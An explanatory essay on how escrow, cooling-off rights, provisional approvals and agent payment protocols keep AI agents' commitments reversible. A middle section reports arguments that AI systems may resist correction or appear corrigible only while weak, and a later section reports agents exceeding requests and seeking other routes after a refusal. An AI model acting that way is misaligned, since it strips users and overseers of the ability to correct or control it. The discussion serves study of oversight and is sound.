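# How escrow, cooling-off rights, chargebacks and similar devices keep delegated commitments reversible

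## Why an agent's commitments bind, and what an undo window adds

Agency is the legal relationship in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and can make commitments that the principal must honour. An undo window is a period when someone can still cancel or reverse such a commitment under a known rule. Escrow, cooling-off rights and card chargebacks all create undo windows, and so does the gap between agreeing a share trade and paying for it. These devices were built for human buyers, sellers and go-betweens, but now they also have to deal with the mistakes of AI agents, which are AI systems that book, pay and take other actions by themselves.

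Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book "a quiet hotel near the conference". The assistant finds a room two streets from the venue that guests praise for its silence, and books it at the cheapest rate. The room turns out to be in a basement with no window, and the rate is non-refundable. The traveller would never have chosen it, but the assistant acted honestly and followed the request as worded. The traveller will usually still have to pay for the room.

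### Why the booking stands

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the standard summary of the American rules. It has no legal force of its own, but courts often follow it. It says an agent has *actual authority* when the agent reasonably believes, at the time of acting, that the principal wishes the act, based on what the principal has conveyed. Because the test is the agent's reasonable belief and not what the traveller privately meant by "quiet", an honest misreading can fall well within the agent's authority. The assistant had only "quiet" and "near the conference" to go on, so it has a decent case that it acted with actual authority.

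Now suppose the traveller had added, "and never book anything I can't cancel", and the assistant forgot. The assistant no longer has actual authority, because it can't reasonably believe that the traveller wants the booking. But the hotel doesn't know about the instruction. If the traveller once told the hotel that the assistant handles all bookings, the assistant still has *apparent authority*, because the hotel reasonably believes that the assistant may book, based on something the traveller said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a teaching text, explains that both kinds of authority need a reasonable belief traceable to the principal, but actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent authority on the third party's. The tracing requirement protects people from strangers who merely claim to act for them.

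An agent's apparent authority can continue after the agent is dismissed. If the traveller sacks the assistant, the actual authority ends, but the hotel may keep relying on the old arrangement for as long as that is reasonable. If the hotel never knew the assistant was acting for someone else, the traveller still cannot, under the Restatement, rely on private limits on the assistant's authority that the hotel would have had no reason to expect.

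If the agent had no authority, the principal can still adopt the deal afterwards by *ratification*. The American Law Institute, in *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, quotes the definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which then counts as if the agent had held actual authority all along. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, the principal must consciously decide to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events. A traveller who reads "windowless basement, no refunds" and answers "fine" has therefore ratified the booking, but one who answers "fine" to a message that reads only "hotel sorted" probably has not.

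The loss falls on the traveller mainly because the hotel cannot see the private instructions. If they counted against the hotel, a careful hotel would have to ring every principal before accepting a booking, and there would be little point in having an agent. A principal could also exploit such a rule by keeping the deals that turn out well and disowning the others, citing an instruction that no outsider can check. The traveller also chose the assistant and worded its instructions.

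The traveller still has a claim against the assistant, since agents owe their principals a duty to stay within their actual authority and follow lawful instructions. This protection is weaker if the assistant is software. According to Kleinberger's textbook (2011), a computer program "cannot be an agent" in the legal sense, even when it serves as a go-between. It owes no duties and has no money, yet the payment may still bind the user. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that under US rules on electronic transfers, a consumer who hands over credentials so that an agent can pay has presumptively authorised the transfer, even one the consumer didn't intend. For credit cards, the test includes apparent authority, which arguably also covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

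According to Goodwin, the law leaves open how to resolve disputes between the user and the company that provides the AI agent. In the firm's example, which resembles the basement room, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour between flights, in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. It is unclear whether the user authorised that. No instruction covers every contingency, so the agent will always fill some gap in a way the user can complain about.

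An undo window makes these rules less burdensome without changing them. In its simplest form, it lets the traveller cancel a binding booking by a deadline without having to prove what "quiet" meant.

### The timeline of a transaction

A typical purchase has five stages: someone approves the terms, the contract becomes binding, money or goods are held, the payment settles, and the buyer uses what they bought. A payment settles when it becomes final, meaning the payment system's own rules no longer let anyone revoke it. The order can vary (a hotel may take payment only after the stay), but it is regular enough to show where each device acts.

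| Device | Where it acts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional approval | Between approve and bind | The agent agrees terms, and nothing binds until the principal confirms. |
| Escrow | Hold | A third party keeps the money until an evaluator, a person or program, finds that the condition for release is true. |
| Settlement lag | Between bind and settle | Time passes before final payment, and some errors surface in it. |
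| Cooling-off right | After bind, sometimes after settle | The buyer cancels within a fixed period without giving a reason. |
| Cancellation for mistake | After bind, with no single deadline | A party escapes a contract that rests on a serious error. |
| Chargeback | After settle, often after use | The card network takes the money back from the merchant. |

### The parts of an undo window

Suppose the same hotel had offered a flexible rate, at twenty pounds more a night, with free cancellation until 6 p.m. two days before arrival. Those terms contain every element of an undo window: how long it lasts, who may use it and on what grounds, what is held in place meanwhile, who pays for a reversal, and what closes it. Here the guest, or anyone acting for the guest, may cancel for any reason or none, and the hotel keeps the room off sale in the meantime. This window closes at a set time. Others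 may close on an event, such as the release of escrowed money or the other side's reliance, meaning what it does or spends because it expects the deal to stand.

When a guest cancels, the hotel may be left with an empty room, and everyone on the flexible rate pays for it, including guests who never cancel. This works as long as the hotel can predict how many guests will cancel, so it can price in even a high cancellation rate if the rate is steady. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, discuss "rollbacks", ways of voiding or undoing what an AI agent did. They expect some merchants to resist rollbacks because merchants cannot predict demand if buyers undo orders at highly variable rates.

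They also raise the problem of moral hazard. If undoing is easy, users have less reason to watch their agents and developers have less reason to build good oversight, and whoever runs the undo mechanism bears the cost of both lapses. They suggest borrowing a remedy from insurance and charging premiums, deductibles or co-payments to those who want rollbacks. The extra twenty pounds a night is already such a premium.

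Having a window is one thing and being in time to use it is another. Call its length W, counted from the moment it opens. The traveller needs some time n to notice that anything is wrong, d to decide what to do, and a to act. The window helps only if

n + d + a < W

and only if the thing given is still recoverable at that point. Take a window of 48 hours from booking. A traveller who reads the confirmation after 20 hours, spends 3 hours looking at alternatives and cancels in ten minutes is comfortably inside it. A traveller who discovers the basement on arrival, three weeks later, is not, and no amount of speed in deciding or cancelling would have changed that.

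The time it takes to notice a mistake is often harder to shorten than the time it takes to cancel, which better software can cut to almost nothing. The assistant who read "quiet" as "windowless" will read the confirmation the same way and see nothing wrong, so the principal, or someone else who knows what the principal wanted, has to notice the mistake. When agents make many commitments at once, there are too few such people to check them all, and by the time someone notices a mistake, later commitments may depend on the faulty one. If a mistake shows only on delivery, the undo window needs to open on delivery.

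Recovery can fail even inside the undo window. A right to cancel does little if the seller has gone bankrupt with the money, or if the agent has sent a confidential document and the recipient has read it.

### Reversal and compensation

*Reversal* puts the parties back where they were before the commitment. *Compensation* is a second act, often a payment, that makes up for a commitment nobody can reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the distinction precise for AI agents. It calls an action *a* reversible if an inverse action *a*⁻¹ exists, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was.

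An action is compensable if it can't be exactly undone but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such further action exists or if taking it would be too burdensome. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives everyday examples: clearing a draft text field reverses the typing, while a cancellation message only compensates for a notification sent in error.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist; the principal must be able to restore that state without anyone else's intervention; and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. Hardly any purchase is reversible by that standard, because every purchase involves a counterparty. A hotel, for example, has seen the booking and may have turned other guests away. Commerce uses a looser standard,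 in which a reversal restores what each party owes and owns and leaves other effects to be priced in or ignored.

Counting only the refund can miss most of the harm. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a nominal refund does not by itself show that the consequences are bounded. If the hotel relents and refunds the traveller the night before the conference, when every other room nearby has gone, the traveller has the money back but is worse off than before the booking. An undo can also cause new harm because of what has happened since the original action. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased legitimate work that someone had added since.

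Whether an act counts as irreversible depends partly on the institutions around it. *Task-State Governance* lists completing a financial settlement as irreversible, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, put executing a financial trade in the same class. This is a sensible assumption for the software that carries out the transaction. But a chargeback can still return a cardholder's money after settlement. The original payment stays final, and the money comes back through a new transfer of funds under the card network's rules.

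### The argument from correctability

Employers cannot write instructions that cover everything, but they delegate anyway, in part because they can correct most mistakes afterwards. If that is why people tolerate agents who understand them imperfectly, then an AI system that tries to do what its user intends, and sometimes gets it wrong, might be tolerable for the same reason. Some AI researchers call such a system "aligned", since they require only that it try to do what its operator wants.

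The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the best-known version of this argument for AI in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI system corrigible if, among other things, it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes and stay in control. His central claim is that such a system need not start out exactly right. Even if it slightly misunderstands what its overseer wants, it can tell that the overseer would want the misunderstanding reduced, so it helps reduce it. By contrast, if a system accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight divergence in those values could make the two adversaries. Christiano hopes for AI in which probable errors "will be gracefully corrected".

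The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that safe instruction-following allows far more "error tolerance" than building an AI whose values one would trust to shape the future unsupervised. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Seth Herd lists as a strength of instruction-following that it eases the need to get everything right on the first real try. He had earlier proposed "do what I mean and check" in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, where the checking amounts to provisional approval.

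The main doubt is whether the system will let anyone correct it. Herd raises this doubt about his own position, because a system trained to carry out its last instruction has a reason to stop people from changing that instruction before it has finished. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more generally that many partly learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further updates, and proposes a way to construct goals without that incentive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, also worries that a system might seem corrigible while it is weaker than people and behave quite differently once it is stronger. Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's picture of how such a system would reason, but grants that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar conditions and is not adequate protection by itself. Carlsmith concedes that error tolerance gives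 no extra reassurance about the first attempt on which safety depends.

These are serious doubts about very capable systems. Even if all of them were resolved, the basement room would still present a more ordinary problem. Christiano's argument concerns correcting the *agent*. An assistant that readily accepts correction, and never again books a room without a window, still leaves the traveller booked into the basement. The comparison with human agents requires the *commitment* to be correctable too, and that depends on hotels, banks, card networks and courts.

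Chan and colleagues note that an agent that misunderstands its user could commit funds to a project the user does not support. They propose rollbacks for incorrect transactions, and prevention or compensation where a transaction cannot be undone. Tomašev and colleagues propose tighter controls on irreversible tasks than on reversible ones. Both proposals depend on knowing which commitments people can take back in practice, and whether n + d + a stays below W when software makes the purchase but a person still has to notice a problem.

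## Provisional approvals: the agent agrees, the principal confirms

A bad commitment does the least harm if it is caught before it binds anyone. In a provisional approval, the agent negotiates terms, both sides record them as not yet binding, and the principal then confirms or refuses them. The traveller's assistant could have asked the hotel to hold the room until six o'clock and sent the traveller a description. If the traveller had spotted the word "basement" and refused, there would have been no booking to reverse, and the hotel would have lost a few hours in which it might have sold the room.

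Principals don't always answer, so the arrangement also needs a default rule for silence. If silence means refusal, the hold lapses at six and the traveller has no room, whereas if it means consent, the traveller is booked into the basement. With an undo window, a principal who takes too long to notice, decide and act is bound by the commitment. With a provisional approval that lapses, the same principal loses the deal instead. That is usually the smaller loss, though not if it was the last room in town.

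### Treaties and pay deals

Governments have long worked this way, because an envoy abroad could rarely consult the capital before signing. The rules now stand in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Under Article 12, a representative can sign *ad referendum*, meaning subject to approval back home, and the signature counts as a full one only if the state confirms it. Article 14 covers ratification, in which the representative signs and the state gives its consent later, after whatever procedure its constitution requires. In the United States that normally includes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. (In agency law, "ratification" means adopting a deal that the agent had no authority to make. With treaties it is a second step that everyone planned from the start.)

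The second step protects a state when its negotiator disobeys instructions. Suppose a government privately tells its negotiator never to accept a certain clause, but the negotiator accepts it and gives the state's final consent. Under Article 47, the government can't use the instruction to invalidate that consent unless it told the other states about the instruction beforehand. The traveller was in much the same position with the hotel. If the negotiator instead signs subject to ratification, the government can still read the clause and refuse to ratify.

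The other side also needs protection while it waits for ratification. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a state that has signed subject to ratification not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. For example, a state that has signed a treaty to hand over a power station shouldn't strip out the turbines while its parliament debates. The duty ends when the state makes clear that it won't join, as the United States did in 2002 in a short letter to the United Nations about the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

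The Convention sets no deadline for ratifying, so a treaty can remain unconfirmed for decades if governments don't respond, which is a serious nuisance for technical rules. Amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments governments adopted from 1966 onwards received enough acceptances. The 1974 version treats silence as acceptance for most technical amendments, which now take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object.

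When an American union's bargaining committee reaches a pay deal with an employer, the agreement is tentative, and in most unions the members then vote on it. William Simkin, who ran the federal mediation service, reported in *Refusals to Ratify Contracts* (1968) that members had rejected settlements in about 9% of the service's mediated cases in 1964 and about 14% in 1967. Those disputes were difficult enough to need a mediator, so the rate across all contracts was probably lower.

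Principals can get better terms by refusing to confirm a deal. In September 2024 machinists at Boeing voted by about 95% to reject a deal that their own leaders had recommended, which offered a 25% rise over four years. They rejected a second offer of 35% and accepted a third of 38% in November, after more than seven weeks on strike. These principals clearly didn't approve the deal automatically, but they were voting on one contract that would set their pay for years, so they had good reason to read it.

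### Accelerated approval: using the product before the final decision

A union pay deal normally takes effect only after the members approve it. But refusal gets harder when people start using what was agreed during the provisional period. The best-measured example is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) accelerated approval procedure. No agent negotiates for a principal here, but the approval is provisional and conditional, and there is a record of how often it was later withdrawn.

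Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit such as longer life. The company can then sell the drug, but it must run further trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA converts the approval into a regular one if the trials succeed, and can withdraw it if they fail or the company doesn't run them properly.

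In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (*JAMA*, 2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff tracked 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval, which is provisional, between 2013 and 2017. Each had more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 of the approvals (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years.

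Only 20 of the 46 had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or better, so at least nine of the 29 conversions were based on weaker evidence, often another surrogate. Over the study period, the time from approval to withdrawal improved from 9.9 years to 3.6, but the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

Withdrawing an approval can take years, as it did with Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011. The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, found in 2019 that births before 35 weeks were about as common with the drug (11%) as with a placebo (11.5%). That autumn, an advisory committee voted nine to seven for withdrawal. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company contested it. At a hearing two years later, advisers voted fourteen to one against the drug. The FDA withdrew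 it in April 2023, twelve years after approval and four years after the trial result.

The delay arose partly because the drug was already in use. American women at high risk could get Makena from their doctors, so few had reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and about three-quarters of the participants came from other countries. The company then argued that the trial had studied the wrong women. Sales during the provisional period had thus made the decisive evidence harder to collect, and they gave the company grounds to dispute it and a financial reason to keep doing so.

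Patients and doctors come to rely on a drug too. When the FDA moved to revoke its approval of Avastin for breast cancer, women who believed the drug was keeping them alive testified at the 2011 hearing. Some may have been right about their own case, and a trial average couldn't prove them wrong. Refusing a new drug disappoints people who might have benefited, but withdrawing one takes it away from patients already on it.

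The default rule made all this worse, because the FDA had to act to withdraw Makena while the company only had to wait. Congress changed the procedure in December 2022 but kept that default. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report on their trials about every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster process. Starting the trial first is probably the most useful change, since the company can recruit patients before they can get the drug outside the trial.

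An AI agent's principal can run into the same problem on a small scale. A provisional commitment stays easy to refuse only if nobody acts on it before the principal decides. If an agent signs a business up for accounting software "subject to confirmation" and then moves the invoices into it, the manager who reviews the contract a week later can't refuse it without having to move the invoices back.

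### The EU's proposed choice of confirmation

The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November, would add provisional approval to consumer law for software that makes contracts. The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026), so the details may change. The rules would apply twelve months after the final regulation enters into force.

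Article 26 covers businesses that offer consumers an "automated system", software that can make decisions with legal effect for its user without human intervention. The law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that this includes both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. When consumers first use the agent, they must expressly choose whether to confirm every contract, only the kinds of contract they specify, or none. Their criteria can include a maximum price and, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), time limits. They can change the setting at any time.

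Because the choice has to be express, a consumer who clicks past the settings page hasn't authorised the agent to act without confirmation. That is a sensible default. Many people might begin by confirming everything. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a survey, cited by UK regulators, in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and only 11% trusted it to place an order.

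Confirmation gives consumers little protection if they can't see what they are confirming. The agent must therefore present the key information, including the price and the seller's identity, before asking for consent, according to *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* in the Czech trade magazine CIOtrends. It is unclear whether key information would include the fact that a hotel room has no windows.

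If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen never to confirm. For example, if the traveller has given a booking agent full autonomy but the hotel pays the agent's provider to suggest rooms, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask before booking. If the provider were funded only by subscriptions and had no conflict of interest, the agent could book without asking.

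William Fry describes this rule as a duty of loyalty in the form of a product specification. It is a neat way to approximate a duty that software can't legally owe, but its scope is uncertain. Another law firm, Bristows, asks whether a commission that falls due only after a completed sale counts as payment "for proposing" the contract, according to CIOtrends. A shop's own assistant presumably has an interest in every sale it suggests, and would then always have to ask before buying from that shop. The rule also relies on the conflicted business to design the screen that discloses the conflict. If many agents are funded by commission, consumers will see that screen often and may learn to dismiss it.

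Article 27 covers contracts in which software acts on both sides, such as a consumer's buying agent and a shop's selling agent. The shop could supply the legally required information in a machine-readable format, and would no longer need the button marked "order with obligation to pay", since there may be no person to press it. The consumer would get a readable confirmation afterwards. Consumers who have opted out of confirming might first learn of the deal from that message, and would then have to rely on later devices, such as the right to withdraw after purchase, to get out of it.

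The proposal also has gaps. Article 26 excludes financial services, where a wrong transaction can be very hard to reverse. As William Fry points out, the proposal also leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so 27 legal systems would decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads its instructions.

### A review queue in which silence means no

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for AI agents that spend cryptocurrency, including a detailed confirmation process. Two agents can negotiate for up to ten rounds by default, but their agreement alone moves no money. The buyer's agent still needs a signature on the payment commitment, which it can't produce by itself. The signing software first checks the request against a policy the principal has approved.

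A policy can contain eight checks, including a cap on each payment, a list of permitted recipients, permitted hours and a rolling budget. If the request passes every check in any one policy, the software signs without asking anybody. Otherwise it puts the request in a review queue with the reason it failed, an urgency level and a deadline. The principal can approve, reject or modify the request from a phone. If the principal does nothing for 30 minutes (the default), the request expires and counts as refused.

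So a sleeping principal can't accidentally buy anything outside the policy, but legitimate deals expire too. Someone who misses three good offers during meetings will be tempted to loosen the policy, and Wang makes that harder by requiring a fingerprint or face scan for changes such as a bigger budget. The principal can also freeze the agent, which rejects all its waiting requests but doesn't recall payments already sent.

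The protocol doesn't protect well against mistakes by a principal who is awake but tired. Wang concedes that an attacker could trigger, say, 50 requests in 30 minutes, or one every 36 seconds, until the principal starts approving without looking. AESP doesn't yet limit the rate of requests or detect fatigue. Wang adds that if the principal approves everything, the only protection left is whatever the checks block automatically. This seems to overstate the remaining protection, because the full protocol sends every request that fails the checks to the queue, where a principal who approves everything would approve the violations too.

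There are no experimental results yet. The planned evaluation uses 1,500 synthetic requests and assumes that the principal answers each review optimally, so it won't test how well real principals answer reviews, which is the part most likely to fail.

### How often people just say yes

The best data come from programmers, whose AI agents ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these prompts. This rate doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Testing their attention requires inserting a command that they ought to refuse.

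Anthropic ran an experiment through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", which replaces the human reviewer with a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The human reviewers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

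Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may check more carefully when they could lose something. Some evidence does come from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the sessions, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

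Code review is a true provisional approval, since an agent's code normally doesn't join the project until a reviewer accepts it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers over time and found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of code from the agent Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from Devin. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which the study interprets as a sign that they approved more out of habit than because they had learned the agents were good.

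Some people stop reading permission prompts altogether. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read the prompts carefully and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Reading doesn't always help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that users had switched on automatic approval in 80 and had faced uninformative prompts in 31. One of those prompts asked permission to run a routine-looking setup script, with no hint of what the script would do.

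Shoppers may be more careful than programmers, because a price is easier to understand than a command and the money is their own. But when people approve by reflex, the prompt shifts responsibility for the assistant's mistake to them without catching it. The traveller who taps "approve" under the words "lower ground floor, non-refundable" has authorised the booking, and can no longer easily blame the assistant for misunderstanding "quiet".

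People do refuse when an approval request is worth considering. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be requests for a better draft, but the users are at least reading the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. It also cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may act freely, reduced permission prompts by 84%.

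An agent can still depart from a plan the user has approved. The programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions. Agents also look for another route when a user refuses one, so a refusal needs to cover the outcome as well as the step. The study suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. A travel-booking agent would then book a room with free cancellation without asking, but check with the traveller before booking a nonrefundable one.

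## Escrow: a third party holds the money until a condition is met

A principal who has approved a purchase can still withhold the money from the seller until delivery by paying it into escrow. If the agreed condition is never met, the principal gets the money back. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Trust* that neither side can withdraw the money alone while it is in escrow. The seller has to deliver first, and the principal needs an agreed reason to take it back.

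### A house sale

Suppose a buyer in California agrees to pay $500,000 for a house. She pays a $15,000 deposit to an escrow company instead of the seller. Buyer and seller both sign written instructions listing what the company must receive before it pays anyone. The list usually includes a signed deed, the rest of the price, and a report that nobody else has a claim on the house. Once everything has arrived, the company sends the deed to the county to be recorded and pays the seller.

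The sale may also fall through. If the contract depends on a mortgage and the bank turns the buyer down in time, she gets her $15,000 back. If she changes her mind after the deadlines have passed, the seller can usually keep it.

The parties may disagree about which of these happened. For example, the buyer may say the inspector found a cracked foundation, while the seller says the buyer just changed her mind. The escrow company keeps the deposit, without deciding who is right, until both sides sign new instructions or a court or arbitrator rules. It can also hand the money to a court and leave the dispute. Meanwhile neither side has the money, which favours whoever can wait longer. California discourages stalling by making a party who refuses in bad faith to release the deposit liable for up to $1,000 in extra damages, plus legal fees.

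Escrow's main strength is that nobody has to recover the money from the seller if the condition isn't met. The third party still holds it, so the buyer can get a refund even if the seller goes bankrupt.

But someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, and escrow suits house sales partly because a signed deed is easy to check. It would have done little for the traveller in the basement room, because the hotel supplied exactly the room the assistant booked. It would have helped only if the condition had been "the room is quiet and the guest is happy with it", and few hotels would agree to that.

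Escrow also ties up money. Neither the buyer nor the seller can use it until it is released, even if the seller has already paid for materials or staff.

Escrow protects the parties to a deal from each other, but the company holding the money may also fail. LandAmerica 1031 Exchange Services, which was similar to an escrow company, held money for Americans who had sold one investment property and planned to buy another. It had put much of that money into securities that it couldn't sell when their market froze in 2008, and it filed for bankruptcy that November with roughly $400 million of customers' money tied up. A court later ruled that the money belonged to the bankrupt company's estate, so customers had to make claims alongside the other creditors.

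### Marketplaces and card holds

Paying a company to read documents for weeks is feasible for a house sale but not for a $10 phone case. Online marketplaces made escrow cheap by standardising the condition. The best-known example is Alipay, which the Chinese company Alibaba introduced in 2003 for its shopping site Taobao. The buyer pays Alipay, which tells the seller to ship. When the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived, Alipay pays the seller.

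Buyers often forget to confirm receipt, so Alipay needs a default rule for silence, as a provisional approval does. If the buyer doesn't complain within a set period, typically about ten days for an ordinary parcel, Alipay treats the silence as acceptance and releases the money automatically. A buyer who opens the parcel late may miss the deadline.

Taobao overtook eBay's Chinese site within about three years, and eBay handed that site to a local partner at the end of 2006. Escrow probably helped Taobao, because it let people buy from strangers when few had credit cards. But Taobao also let sellers list goods for free while eBay charged for listings, and eBay's site still lost ground after adding an escrow service in 2004. We therefore can't tell from Taobao's growth how much trade escrow created.

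Alipay eventually held so much customer money that the risk of the holder failing or cheating became a national concern. Since 2019, China's central bank has required payment companies to deposit all such money with it.

Card payments can include a shorter, simpler hold. When a guest checks in, the hotel may ask the card's issuer to *authorise* £300. The issuer reduces the guest's available credit by that amount, but no money moves. At checkout the hotel *captures* the actual bill, say £260, and the issuer releases the rest. If a merchant never captures anything, the hold lapses, often after about a week for online purchases and up to about a month for hotels and car hire.

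Authorisation resembles escrow in that the seller can count on the money but doesn't have it yet. Unlike escrow, it involves no neutral party checking a condition, because the seller decides when to capture the payment. Even a short hold can inconvenience the buyer. An American petrol pump may hold up to $175 on a card before the driver buys $40 of fuel, and with a debit card the driver can't spend the held money on anything else.

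### Instant payment and held payment for AI agents

The simplest payment systems for AI agents don't hold money in escrow. With x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, an agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast, and the site replies with a price. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment, and the site sends the forecast.

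According to *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026), nobody can reverse x402's basic payment after it executes, and any refund is a separate payment that the seller chooses to make. Instant bank transfers are often final too. x402's basic payment is fine for buying a forecast that costs a fraction of a cent, but it's a poor way to buy a flight, which costs hundreds of dollars and which travellers often cancel.

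In 2025, Coinbase and Shopify published an alternative, the Commerce Payments Protocol. It copies the card system's authorise-and-capture sequence, but the buyer's stablecoins actually move into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that transfers money by fixed rules. An *operator*, usually a payment company, runs the sequence using six operations.

| Operation | What happens to the money | Who starts it |
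|---|---|---|
| Authorize | It moves from the buyer into the contract for a limited time. | Operator, with the buyer's signature |
| Capture | The contract pays the seller, less a fee. | Operator |
| Charge | Authorize and capture happen in one step. | Operator, with the buyer's signature |
| Void | The contract returns it to the buyer before capture. | Operator |
| Reclaim | The buyer takes it back after the hold expires. | Buyer |
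| Refund | The seller or the operator pays the buyer back after capture. | Operator |

Reclaim is the most important addition because it lets the buyer recover uncaptured money once the hold expires, even if the operator has gone bankrupt or stopped answering. The buyer can't reclaim the money before then, so the hold protects against a seller who doesn't deliver but gives the buyer no right to change their mind. A traveller who spots the word "basement" ten minutes after authorising has to ask the operator to void the payment or wait to see whether the hotel confirms the room before the hold expires.

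### One flight, three deadlines

The Commerce Payments Protocol doesn't coordinate its hold on the buyer's money with the seller's hold on the goods. When an airline reserves a seat, it sets a time limit for issuing the ticket. If the reservation expires before the escrow, the buyer's money stays locked in escrow for a seat the airline may have sold to someone else. If the escrow expires first, the airline may issue a ticket just as the buyer takes the money back.

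Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose the Agentic Settlement Protocol to fix this. It adds a third deadline, after which nobody may issue the ticket against that payment, and requires

t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ

Here t_issue is the new deadline, t_h is when the escrow hold expires and t_e is when the airline releases the seat. M is a safety margin for sending the capture and making it final on the blockchain, and δ allows for differences between clocks. The planned first deployment allows 60 seconds to send the capture, 120 seconds for the blockchain to include it and 30 seconds for clock error, plus a short time to finality, which is less than five minutes in total.

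Suppose the traveller's agent asks for a flight to the conference at noon, and the airline holds a seat until 18:00. The software that connects the airline to the protocol could set the escrow to expire at 17:59 and the issue deadline at 17:50. It puts the price, $512.40, and all three times into a signed offer. The agent's payment authorisation contains a fingerprint of that offer, so the contract rejects the payment if anyone changes the terms afterwards. The agent signs, and $512.40 moves into escrow.

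Ordinarily, the airline issues the ticket during the afternoon and the operator captures the payment. With the paper's example fee of 1.5%, the seller gets $504.71 after $7.69 in fees.

Suppose the airline's system stalls and recovers at 17:52. The seat is still on hold, but the connecting software must not issue the ticket, because a capture might not become final before the escrow expires. The operator voids the payment, or the traveller's agent reclaims it at 17:59. The traveller gets all the money back, but has lost an afternoon and perhaps the chance to book at that fare.

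The rule can still fail if the operator is slow. If the airline issues the ticket at 17:49 but the operator's capture arrives at 18:01, the contract rejects the capture. The buyer can then reclaim the money, leaving the airline unpaid. The protocol makes the operator pay the airline from its own funds, which is sensible because the operator chose the safety margin and runs the system that was too slow.

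Escrow loses its main advantage after capture, because the seller then has the money. If the traveller cancels, the airline's fare rules determine the refund. The operator first tries to take the refund from the seller's account. If that account is empty, the operator tries a reserve withheld from the seller's earlier sales, then payments it hasn't yet released, and finally its own pool.

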